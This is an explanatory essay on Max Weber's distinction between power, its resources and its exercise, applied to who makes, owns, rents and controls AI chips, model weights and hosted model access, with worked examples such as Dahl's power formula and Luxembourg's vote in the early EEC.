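# Weber's distinction between possessing power and exercising it, applied to AI compute and model access

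## What did Weber mean by power, and did he separate having it from using it?

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined power as the chance of getting one's way even when others resist, and most social scientists who write about power still start from his definition. A company may own a large share of the world's AI chips and still lose a dispute with a government that owns hardly any, so owning the chips and the best models may not mean deciding what happens. People who discuss artificial intelligence often conclude that it does, because they use the word "power" for ownership, which is easier to count.

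Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run it. Many users have neither and rely on hosted access, which means the model runs on its provider's machines and the provider can limit or withdraw the service. Compute, weights, data and access to models are *holdings*, meaning resources on which power may be based.

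The question arises from a worry about AI-enabled power concentration, in which a very small group uses AI to gain power over most other people. Analysts who study such dangers write threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what obstacles they would face. Holdings are an obvious starting point because analysts can count chips but can't count the chance of winning a future fight. How useful that count is depends on what power is and how it relates to what people own.

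### The definition, clause by clause

Weber (1922) defines power (*Macht*) as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. Weber wrote no formula, but A's power on some matter could be written as P(A gets what it wants | others resist). The definition comes from *Economy and Society*, which Weber left unfinished at his death. The German text was published in 1922, and an English translation of its opening part followed in 1947 as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*.

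The German word behind "probability" is *Chance*, which Weber also used to define the state and legitimacy. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, regards it as the original part of the definition. In another passage Weber wrote that a chance "might be very great, or infinitely small", and Anter concludes that no sharp line divides the powerful from the powerless. So whether a company has power has no yes-or-no answer. Its chance of getting its way on a planning permit differs from its chance on an export ban.

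In *Analytical Considerations of 'Power' as the Basis and the Goal of 'Empowerment'*, a paper for a UN meeting on poverty, the Cornell social scientist Norman Uphoff (2012) goes through Weber's definition clause by clause. He points out that power is an estimate made before the event, while success or failure is a fact known afterwards. The estimate can be as high as 0.9999 and the actor can still fail. A single defeat therefore does not show that the loser had little power, since an actor with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, and a single victory does not show that the winner had much.

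Uphoff also suggests scoring partial success, with 0.75 for a favourable compromise and 0.10 for a near-defeat that saves face. That seems to confuse being sure of getting three-quarters of a demand with having a three-in-four chance of getting all of it, and Weber's definition concerns the chance.

Weber also ties power to the will, so an actor has power only with regard to something it wants. Uphoff takes this to mean that power is narrower than causation. A company whose product puts a profession out of work has had an enormous effect, but that effect is a sign of power in Weber's sense only if the company wanted it. This also means that, by their own standards, a person who wants little and gets all of it is powerful, while a person who wants a great deal and gets a tenth of it is not. Uphoff accepts this for his own subject, the empowerment of poor people. It makes companies and governments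 harder to compare, and the sensible remedy is to choose one matter first and then ask how likely each actor would be to prevail on it.

Weber's definition does not require anyone to resist. The translation "despite resistance" suggests that somebody must, but the German original, reprinted in the online document collection German History Intersections, reads "auch gegen Widerstreben", *even* against resistance, and the newer translation that Anter quotes keeps the "even". If the others give in because they expect to lose, the power still exists. Anter notes that subjects may also hate a ruler and even rebel without ending the power relationship, which lasts until the chance of prevailing is gone.

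Uphoff reads the same clause as a point about the resources it takes to get one's way, since getting something that nobody opposes, like air to breathe, is hardly power. He adds that people with a reputation for power can get their way using almost no resources, but that such power can collapse quickly when no resources back it. Weber does not say how strong the resistance is supposed to be, and the probability of prevailing depends heavily on this. A firm might easily outlast one ministry's half-hearted objections but have no hope against a government that considers the matter vital.

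The remaining clause, "regardless of the basis", matters most for the AI question. Money, votes, weapons, reputation or a large stock of chips can all support a chance of getting one's way, and Weber doesn't rank any of them above the others. Two actors can therefore be equally powerful on different bases, and equal holdings don't guarantee equal power. Uphoff classifies the possible bases as economic, social, political, informational, moral and physical. Chips are an economic basis, and model weights are perhaps an informational one. The government in the opening example has few chips or weights, but it speaks in the name of the state and has police, so it is well ahead on political and physical bases.

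Power also depends on what others have. Anter observes that Weber agreed with Thomas Hobbes that power presupposes an imbalance, "for what all have equally is nothing". If every firm in an industry can rent the same model on the same terms, the rental gives none of them an advantage over the others, however useful it is, though it may give the provider an advantage over all of them.

### Why Weber preferred to study domination

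After defining power, Weber more or less dropped the concept. In the 1947 translation he calls it "highly comprehensive", which sounds almost like praise, but his German phrase, *soziologisch amorph*, means "sociologically shapeless". His reason was that "all conceivable qualities of a person and all conceivable combinations of circumstances" might put someone in a position to impose his will. A concept that fits a prime minister, a good debater and an attractive dinner guest equally well gives little help to a sociologist who wants to explain how large numbers of people come to act in a coordinated way.

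Anter calls this an unfortunate decision. Weber could have drawn up a typology of forms of power, as he did for forms of rule. Because he did not, the concept went undeveloped for decades, until the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven and the sociologist Heinrich Popitz took it up. Anyone who applies Weber to a new subject has the same problem, because he explains very well what power is but says almost nothing about how a given resource produces it.

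Weber chose to study *Herrschaft*, which the 1947 translation renders as "imperative control", Anter as "rulership", and many others as domination. Domination is much narrower than power: it is the chance that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Obedience in Weber's sense means that people act as if the content of the command were the reason for acting, whatever they privately think of it. They may obey out of dull habit or cool calculation, but every genuine case of domination involves some minimum of willingness, some interest in obeying, which power does not require.

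Domination also tends to need other people to carry it out, though strictly it exists wherever one person successfully gives orders to another. Weber's example of a ruler without an administrative staff is the head of a household. His next example is a Bedouin chief who levies payments from the caravans that pass his stronghold. The chief controls the travellers while they pass, even though they are a changing group of strangers who belong to no common organisation. He can do this because his followers use force when necessary.

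Weber thought that ruling a large number of people normally requires an administrative staff. This is a definite group of supposedly reliable people who can be expected to carry out the ruler's general policy and specific commands.

A chief's command to the many therefore goes first to the few, who have to obey it. Custom, personal affection, material interest or ideals may tie them to the chief. Weber thought that material interest alone was a rather unstable tie, and that even all these motives together were not reliable enough. Normally, the few must also believe that the chief's position is legitimate.

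Weber allowed for an extreme case in which a chief can stop claiming any legitimacy in his subjects' eyes, because they are helpless and he and his guards share an interest against them. But the guards still need a reason to follow him, and Weber insisted that the nature of this reason shapes the whole system. A ruler whose officials have stopped carrying out orders has very little domination, even if his treasury is full.

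### The bank and the cartel

Weber's best-known illustration of the difference between power and domination comes from finance, and it applies to AI companies with little adjustment. A firm with a monopoly can dictate terms to those who deal with it. Weber called this economic power, not authority. He classed it with other influence that comes from being superior in some respect, such as erotic attractiveness or skill in sport or discussion. Even a big bank's ability to force other banks into a cartel does not by itself give it authority over them.

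To have authority over the other banks, the big bank's management would have to give them orders and claim that they must obey. It would also have to be likely that they would obey simply because it was an order, whatever it contained, and someone would have to supervise the execution. Banks that join a cartel under pressure do so because they judge staying out to be worse, which doesn't show that they would replace their directors if the big bank told them to. The big bank has power over them, but only on matters where it can make refusing worse than complying.

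A company that sells hosted access to a leading model is in much the same position. It can raise prices or change the terms of use, and customers with no good alternative will accept the changes. But they would not necessarily take its orders about anything else.

Weber also rules out the opposite mistake of seeing authority wherever someone has an enforceable claim. A worker who can sue an employer for unpaid wages and win has a right against the employer but no authority over him. The employer does have authority over how the work is done, even though the worker entered the contract freely.

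The bank example appears twice in *Economy and Society*, with different labels. Weber worked on the project for about ten years and changed his terms along the way. *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2005), a volume of the German collected works, dates most of the older manuscripts to between 1912 and mid-1914. The chapter with the definitions belongs to a later version, which Weber sent to the printer in 1920. His widow, Marianne Weber, published the old and new texts together as a single book.

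In the older part, Weber called domination a special case of power and distinguished two opposite types. Lecture slides by the sociologist Anna Schwarz quote his contrast between domination by virtue of a constellation of interests, above all through a monopoly position, and domination by virtue of authority, meaning a power to command and a duty to obey. The older part describes authority in this sense as a right to obedience that exists "independently of all interest". *Macht* (Gabriel, 2018), a teaching sheet of Weber quotations, also reproduces this phrase.

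So the monopolist, who dominated people in Weber's older manuscripts, has only economic power over them in the 1920 text. Anter thinks we should follow the later usage, and that in the early drafts Weber often wrote "domination" where he meant what he later called power. That seems right, and the narrower meaning of "domination" is also more useful here because it separates two situations that call for different remedies. A monopolist's customers need an alternative supplier, while people under someone's command need a safe way to disobey or a way to remove the commander.

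The older text is still useful for its account of how economic power turns into command. As Anter retells it, a large credit bank can dictate the terms of a loan because of its position in the capital market. If the bank then gets its own directors onto the supervisory board of the company seeking the loan, it can give orders to that company's executives. The decisive step is the appointment, which makes the bank no richer but gives it a seat in a body whose instructions the executives are used to following. This is a small, clear example of *conversion*, the steps by which holdings become power over a particular outcome.

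Weber kept the idea of a sliding scale in 1920. He wrote that "the transitions are gradual", with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. He concluded that the harder it is to tell two things apart in real cases, the more carefully one has to define them.

### Holding, having and using

Weber did not treat having power and using it as a pair of distinct concepts. He separated power from whatever it rests on, and power in general from the special case in which people obey commands. Later readers brought the distinction between possessing and exercising power to his work. The English translation often describes people, such as the head of the household, as "exercising" authority, but Weber does not contrast that word with another for merely having it.

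Anter goes further and holds that for Weber power is not something one could "have" or "possess". On this reading, power arises from action and remains bound to it. Anter credits Weber with freeing social science from the older view, which Anter traces to Hobbes, that power is a kind of good people own. Anter groups Weber with Hannah Arendt, who wrote that power "springs up between men when they act together", and Michel Foucault, for whom it "exists only when it is put into action".

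The part about Hobbes is convincing, because a probability depends on other people, who can change their minds, and so can't be stored like an object. The comparison with Foucault is harder to accept. A chance of prevailing exists before anyone tries to prevail, and Weber writes that the actor is "in a position to" carry out his will. The bank that could force a cartel tomorrow already has that power tonight, before it acts. Anter's own remark that the power relationship lasts as long as the chance does also supports this reading.

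Anter's reading fits domination better than power. Weber also defined domination as a chance, but he added that its existence depends on "the actual presence of one person successfully issuing orders to others". Power can apparently go unused for years, but it is much less clear that domination can, because people have nothing to obey if a ruler never gives an order.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "possessing power", which can mean either holding resources, as when people call an oil state powerful because of its oil, or having the capacity to prevail. Weber had a separate vocabulary for holding resources, which he introduced well before he defined power. In the 1947 translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he describes groups that close themselves to outsiders and share out the advantages they have monopolised. An advantage that a member has permanently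 appropriated is a "right". If it can pass to heirs, it is "property", and if the owner can also sell it, it is "free" property. A company's chips would ordinarily be free property in this sense. A customer's hosted access is often not even a right, because the provider can end it. Weber defined these terms and power independently of each other.

Uphoff developed the separation into a scheme. He had worked on the resources behind power with his teacher Warren Ilchman in the 1960s and returned to them in 1989. His 2012 paper distinguishes power resources, which people can accumulate, spend and exchange, from power results, which are what people achieve by using those resources. Between the two he puts capabilities (the actor's skill and organisation), processes (the rules and procedures the actor has to work through) and context (the surrounding society, including other actors who may resist).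 He writes that "None of these is power itself".

Uphoff compares capability to a coefficient that multiplies the value of a person's resources, so the result is zero if either is zero, however large the other is. The arithmetic is only a sketch, and he concedes that nobody knows how to combine a person's resources into one number that would predict success for every purpose and setting.

Three things therefore need separate names. *Holdings* are the resources. *Power* is the chance of getting one's way on some matter even if others resist. *Exercise* is the use of power to bring about an outcome. Suppose a company with many chips objects to a new export rule. The chips are its holdings. Its power in the matter is the chance that it would get the rule changed against the wishes of the officials who wrote it. If it threatens to build its next data centre abroad and the officials give way,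 it has exercised that power. If it had kept quiet because the rule was not worth a dispute, it would have had just as much power. If it had made the threat and the officials had not cared, the chips would have given it less power than everyone had assumed. Philosophers have since named two common mistakes. The vehicle fallacy equates power with the resources behind it, and the exercise fallacy equates power with its use.

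Both slips are tempting because, as Uphoff remarks, what goes into power and what comes out of it are its most tangible parts. An analyst can count chips and read in the newspaper who won. The chance that connects the two can't be observed, so the analyst has to infer it from the chips, past quarrels, and a judgement about how hard the other side would fight next time.

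## How do later theorists tell resources, power and its use apart?

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described two mistakes about powers of every kind, including political ones. The exercise fallacy is to equate a power with its exercise, and the vehicle fallacy is to equate it with its *vehicle*, the ingredient that explains why something has the power. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate even in a sealed bottle, so the power can't be the drunkenness, which is its exercise. Nor is the power the same thing as the alcohol, which is its vehicle.

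Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes Kenny's complaint that great philosophers had made opposite mistakes about power. David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous, while René Descartes tried to equate the powers of physical bodies with their geometrical properties. Kenny also noted that a person, unlike a substance such as whisky, may choose not to exercise a power even when they have everything needed to do so.

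The political theorist Peter Morriss applied Kenny's point to social power, and the sociologist Steven Lukes used it to criticize other scholars. Lukes says the political scientists Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby committed the exercise fallacy because they treated power as success in getting decisions made. He says analysts who equate power with wealth, status or weapons commit the vehicle fallacy, and he cites the United States in Vietnam and postwar Iraq as a warning to them. He still accepts victories as some evidence of who has power, and a count of resources as a clue to how a society distributes it.

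Dahl looked at decisions because he wanted to test claims that an elite ruled. In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that a small elite ran American society from the top of its corporations, government and armed forces. Mills thought their being in a position to make decisions mattered more than whether they made them. Dahl replied that testing whether such an elite ruled required finding cases where it disagreed with other groups and checking whether it regularly prevailed. He then studied urban renewal, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people prevailed in each. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered that such a study misses the proposals that powerful people keep off the agenda.

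### Dahl's measure

Four years before the New Haven book, Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, had proposed a formula for the amount of power that one actor has over another:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

A is the actor whose power Dahl wants to measure, and B is the person or group subject to it. The letter w stands for something A might do, such as make a threat, and x for B's response. P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". M, from the German *Macht*, is A's power over B with respect to x, by means of w. It is 1 if B always does x when A does w and never does x otherwise, and 0 if A's action makes no difference. It is negative if A's action makes B less likely to do x, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

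In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, and M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The professor has the right to fail students in both cases, and Dahl calls this right the *base* of the power. He describes the base as "inert, passive", because it changes nobody's behaviour until someone exploits it. The same right can therefore go with almost no power or almost complete power over Jones's reading, depending on what the professor is prepared to do with it.

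The subtraction removes what would have happened anyway. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right will see them all do so, but he has no power over them. Under Weber's definition, this is because he couldn't make them obey if they resisted. Under Dahl's, it is because they would keep to the right even if he said nothing.

Dahl's formula doesn't seem to commit the exercise fallacy. The first probability describes what B would do *if* A acted, so the professor's power over Jones is 0.98 even if he never makes the threat. Baldwin defends Dahl along similar lines in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. He argues that the critics attacked one of six working measures of influence in the New Haven study, and that the dispute had little to do with the concept Dahl had defined in 1957. Baldwin is right about the formula, but Lukes can still fairly object to anyone who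 measures power by counting victories.

Dahl knew how easily a researcher could mistake one for the other. He and two colleagues had tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and on taxes between 1946 and 1954. Their formula required knowing what each senator had done before a vote, but no such record existed, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would then rank highest. He called this the problem of the chameleon. A company that publicly supports only laws that are about to pass would look equally influential.

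The formula also doesn't show who has more power in general. Dahl imagined that he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and that the New Haven police could stop half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding to treat the two groups and the two responses as comparable.

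### When the powerful don't need to act

Dahl's formula understates A's power when B gives in before A has done anything. Suppose that a company relies on hosted access to a leading model and is considering building a product that would compete with the provider's. The provider hasn't said anything, but the company is afraid of losing access, and there is a 90% chance that it will drop the plan. An explicit threat from the provider would raise the chance to 95%. According to the formula, the provider's power is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is close to zero.

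Suppose the company would have had only a 20% chance of dropping the plan if it had no reason to fear the provider. Fear has raised the chance by 70 percentage points, but the formula leaves out this increase because the company is already afraid when the provider does nothing. The more frightened the company is, the less difference a threat makes and the lower the provider scores. Weber's test does better here because it counts the provider's ability to cut off access, whether or not anybody has mentioned it.

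The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Lukes's example is a writer under an authoritarian regime who censors himself, so the regime doesn't have to. Lukes calls the regime's advantage inactive power and argues that power is all the greater when its holder can get results without acting, since using power usually takes effort or resources. Inactive power often remains from earlier coercion, but Lukes adds that people can also be wrong about what the powerful would do. If the provider in the example would never cut anyone off, it gets its way only until a customer tests the threat.

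According to Baldwin, Dahl corrected his definition in 1976, after his student Jack Nagel had published a book on the subject, so that it referred to A's preferences instead of A's actions. In the example, we would then compare a provider that wants the plan dropped with one that doesn't mind. If a company with an indifferent provider is as likely to drop the plan as one with nothing to fear, the provider's power is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. This is much closer to what most people would say about the case. But the researcher now has to know what A wants and what B believes A wants, which is harder to find out than what A did.

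But lucky people can also get what they want without acting. The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, built on this idea to argue that capitalists in a democracy are "systematically lucky": society's structure makes politicians do what capitalists want, mostly without any effort by the capitalists. Dowding doesn't deny that capitalists may be powerful too. A challenge to their interests would show whether they are, because people who are only lucky will be unable to respond.

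Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, and ministers understand this without any business having to threaten them. Lukes and Haglund also point out that the Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices, not fate, decide how much power capitalists have.

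Dowding's distinction between luck and power is useful, although his own example doesn't illustrate luck alone. Nagel's idea of looking at preferences helps to separate the two. The provider in the example was lucky if the company would have dropped its plan anyway because the product was no good, but it had power over the company if the company dropped the plan because the provider wanted it to, even if the provider never said so. Investors likewise have power over a minister who keeps taxes low for fear of what they would do.

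### Ability and ableness

Whether someone could get their way also depends on which circumstances we consider. Morriss distinguishes *ability*, which is what an actor can do across a range of circumstances, from *ableness*, which is what the actor can do in the present circumstances. A good swimmer in the middle of a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness. A minister with little support may have the ableness to pass a bill this week, because half the opposition is away, but lack the ability, because the bill would fail in an ordinary week.

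Lukes finds Morriss's words artificial and prefers to speak of context-transcending and context-bound ability, but he keeps the distinction. He notes that resistance affects the two in opposite ways. The minister's ableness is greatest when nobody opposes her. Her ability is greater the more opposition she could overcome, so an easy victory is little evidence of it. An analyst predicting next week's events needs to know about ableness. Ability is more useful for a ten-year forecast, because present circumstances probably won't last that long.

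Menge (2017), in *The role of power in social explanation*, describes a boss who can make her employees work late because they fear she will fire them. Her decision to fire someone takes effect only because the personnel department stops paying him, security keeps him out of the building and the IT department closes his account. These colleagues cooperate because they are fond of her and can't bear to see her sad. She can make people work late now, but she would lose this power if her colleagues became less fond of her, even if her job title and formal right to fire people stayed the same. The colleagues have the role of Weber's administrative staff, and the example illustrates why he cared so much about the staff's reasons for obeying.

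Menge uses the example to argue that there may be no general theory of power, because what gives people power varies so much from case to case. This bears on a disagreement between Dahl and Lukes. Dahl thought that influence over one kind of decision gives no reason to expect influence over another. Lukes holds that power can extend across many issues, so success on one is at least some evidence about the rest. Lukes is probably right when the same resource and loyal staff would be useful on both issues, but someone has to check this. A company's success in a dispute with its customers is weak evidence that it will win its next dispute with a government.

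### Luxembourg's vote

Voting is the one area where the power a resource gives can be calculated exactly, at least on paper. The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, had six members when it began work in 1958. In its Council of Ministers, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Under the main rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

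A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, and Luxembourg had one, so its vote could change the result only if the other countries supplied exactly 11. They had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, which are all even numbers and so can't add up to 11. Luxembourg could therefore never affect whether a proposal passed, although it held about 6% of the votes.

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) works through the example with a measure that Lionel Penrose devised in 1946. Six countries that each vote yes or no can divide in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If a country is on the winning side in a share r of these divisions, its voting power is 2r − 1. A country with no influence is still on the winning side half the time, so its voting power is zero. A country's voting power also equals the chance that it could reverse the outcome by changing its vote, if every country voted at random.

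| Country | Votes | Share of votes | On the winning side (of 64) | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 42 | 5/16 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 38 | 3/16 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 32 | 0 |

Either fallacy would lead us to credit Luxembourg with power it didn't have. Counting votes would suggest that it had half as much power as Belgium. Counting victories would put it on the winning side in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 38 for Belgium, which might suggest that the two countries were almost equally influential.

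France's position also shows the difference between ability and ableness. If Germany and Italy vote yes and the three small countries vote no, the yes side has 8 votes, so France can decide the outcome. If Germany and Italy both vote no, France can't save the proposal, because it and the small countries have only 9 votes. France's ableness depends on how the others vote, while the figure of 5/16 summarises its position across all the possible votes. Luxembourg doesn't have ableness in any of them.

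Textbooks tend to exaggerate this example. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy together had the necessary 12 votes but were one country short, so Luxembourg's support could decide the outcome. The four-country requirement gave Luxembourg some power without giving it more than its one vote. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

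Luxembourg also belonged to the Benelux Union with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the three might have agreed to cast their 5 votes together, in whichever way at least two of them preferred. Luxembourg's voting power would then have been 3/16, the same as Belgium's, and Belgium would have lost nothing. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, mediated and proposed the compromise that settled the crisis the following year. This fits Felsenthal and Machover's distinction between the voting power that comes from the rule alone and actual voting power, which also depends on diplomacy, political weight and how strongly each country feels. The zero in the table means only that Luxembourg's vote gave it no power under one particular rule if the countries voted independently.

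### Dowding's defence of counting resources

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, objects that the vehicle fallacy isn't always a fallacy, because one can measure power by resources if one measures them relative to what other people have. What a sum of money enables someone to do, for instance, depends on how much money others have. Hobbes had already seen that power needs an imbalance. Dowding adds that the concept of power must include strategy from the start, because what a resource is worth depends on what others can do with theirs.

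The Luxembourg example supports him up to a point. Luxembourg's one vote out of 17 gave it no power, and we can work that out from the other countries' votes and the 12 needed to pass a proposal, which are only resources and the rules for using them. So an analyst who calls a company powerful because it has ten times as many chips as its nearest rival may be making a reasonable claim, if the question is which of the two could train a larger model.

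Treating power as resources works less well once the actors hold different kinds of resources. In a vote, everyone has the same kind of resource and a published rule turns it into a result. To compare a company that holds chips with a government that can refuse it an export licence, the analyst would have to count the government's legal authority, the readiness of its officials to carry out orders and the votes it might lose by refusing. These could all be listed as resources, but some of them are facts about what other people are willing to do, like the fondness of the colleagues in Menge's example, and nobody holds those the way a company holds chips. If the list has to include everything that affects the outcome, then "power is resources" is true only because "resources" now means whatever gives people power.

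Even complete information about resources and rules can leave something out. Dowding mentions studies of state supreme courts in the United States, where each judge has one vote. When the judges voted in order of seniority, the first voters were on the winning side more often than when the order was random or the most junior judges voted first. The voting order could still count as a rule, and Dowding could add it to the calculation. Mistakes are harder to add, and in a later paper in *Power, Luck and Freedom*, Dowding accepts that a static account of resources leaves out the contingencies of how people interact, including misperceptions and chance.

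Dowding's reply succeeds against people who reject any measurement of power by resources, but it doesn't show that resources and power are the same thing. It also makes the analyst's job harder, because counting resources relationally requires first working out who would resist and what they could resist with. In a dispute over an export licence, for example, the resources used to resist may have very little to do with chips.

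## What do compute, weights, data and model access give their holders, and who holds them?

Chips and model weights support their holders' power in different ways. Someone who steals a chip deprives its owner of it, but when someone copies model weights, the owner still has them, though they are no longer secret. For each resource, an analyst needs to know what the holder can do with it, whether anyone can copy it, whether one person's use interferes with another's, and who could take it away.

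### Four ways to have the same chips

Compute lets its holder train and run models. Chips can't be copied like files, and a chip one company is using isn't available to another. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who makes, owns and uses them, therefore leaves those chips out of its estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

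A company can have compute because it makes the chips, owns them or rents them, and a government can have it because the data centre is on its territory. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, these are four different parties. Nvidia made the chips. SpaceX owns the data centre because it took over xAI, the AI company that had run it. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of a second site, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The fourth party is the US government, because the data centre is on its territory.

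Each party can do things with the cluster that the others can't. Anthropic decides which models run on it. SpaceX can refuse to renew the lease when it ends, but it can't train its own models there while Anthropic is using every chip. Nvidia has sold the chips and can't simply take them back, though it can choose who gets the next generation first. American authorities can tax the site, hold up its permits or, with a legal basis, shut it down, but they can't train a model there just because the site is in Tennessee.

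Still more parties may be involved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions that outside investors or data-centre developers jointly own some of xAI's sites, and that a technology company may pledge a cluster it owns as collateral for a loan. The lender has no say over the chips while the borrower pays, but could end up with them if the borrower defaults.

Epoch AI keeps separate records of owners and users, so it lists Colossus 1 under SpaceX in its data on owners and under Anthropic in its data on users. Both entries are correct, but to work out who could stop a training run there, an analyst would also need the lease and some idea of how a Tennessee judge would rule.

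### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, begins with Weber's definition of power and then lists some companies' holdings. It reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google "control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity".

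The last figure is wrong, probably because of a copying error. In a short notice, Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds to *five* companies, the three that Stead and Hobbs name plus Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's fuller analysis puts the five companies' share at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Meta alone owned about 10% of the world total, which leaves at most 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle combined, so the first three can't have reached two-thirds. "Control" is also too strong a word, though the notice uses it, because the data measure ownership and these companies rent out much of what they own.

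The origins of the other two figures are less clear. The figure for Nvidia is plausible, but it measures money spent in one quarter, and Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold computing power equivalent to over 13 million of its H100 chips, while all makers together had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, which puts Nvidia's share at roughly 65%. Price may explain part of the difference, since the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves tend to be cheaper. TSMC manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and "the most advanced semiconductors" include processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips.

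Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 look like this:

| Who | Share of world AI compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Five US companies, as owners | 71% | Epoch AI: chip sales, divided among the buyers |
| Google, as owner | about 25% | Epoch AI: the same method; mostly Google's own chips |
| Meta, as owner | about 10% | Epoch AI: the same method |
| All Chinese companies, as owners | just over 5% | Epoch AI: the same method, without smuggled chips |
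| OpenAI, as user | 10–15% of working chips | Epoch AI: the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Five best-equipped AI developers, as users | probably under half of working chips | Epoch AI: several rougher estimates added together |

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by starting from chipmakers' sales and dividing the chips among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing how many simple operations each is rated to perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance depends on the task, and a chip may sit unused for weeks or months after it is sold.

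This delay explains why OpenAI's share is a range. Its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million sold were working by then, and OpenAI's share was 11%. If it takes six months, 12 million were working and the share was about 14%. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip count by a different method, from its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, and got 1.64 million, so the first count seems fairly solid.

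OpenAI rents almost all of these chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI used, but outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's compute went into choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI thinks Meta's laboratory for advanced models probably had less compute than OpenAI, so ranking AI developers by the chips their companies own would give the wrong order.

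The low figure for China's share is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate of over 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, but it would take millions to bring China close to the American companies.

There are no comparable figures for how much compute is located in each country. American companies often build data centres abroad, so their 71% share of ownership is not the share of compute located in the United States. Epoch AI tracks the sites of many large data centres, but these sites hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. A government can't use the ownership data to work out how much compute its own inspectors could reach.

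These numbers also go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, a company with 25% of the world's compute that bought nothing for a year would end up with less than 8%, even if it kept every chip. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Both companies' shares of the world's compute are probably larger now than at the end of 2025. They may also soon own more of the compute they use. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, describes the AI laboratories as turning into large data-centre companies.

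### Weights, open and closed

Model weights are files that can be copied at almost no cost. Any number of people can run the same weights at once without interfering with one another, provided each has enough compute. Large models need a lot of it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold the model.

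Whoever has the weights can run the model, train it further for a new purpose, or remove the safeguards its developer built in. The developer can't undo a theft by getting the file back, because the thief may have made copies. Security therefore matters much more for weights than for chips, which are heavy and useless without a lot of electricity. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

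Some developers publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. A developer can't take back weights it has published, though it can stop publishing new ones. It can also attach a licence, but it can enforce the licence only against people whom a court can reach.

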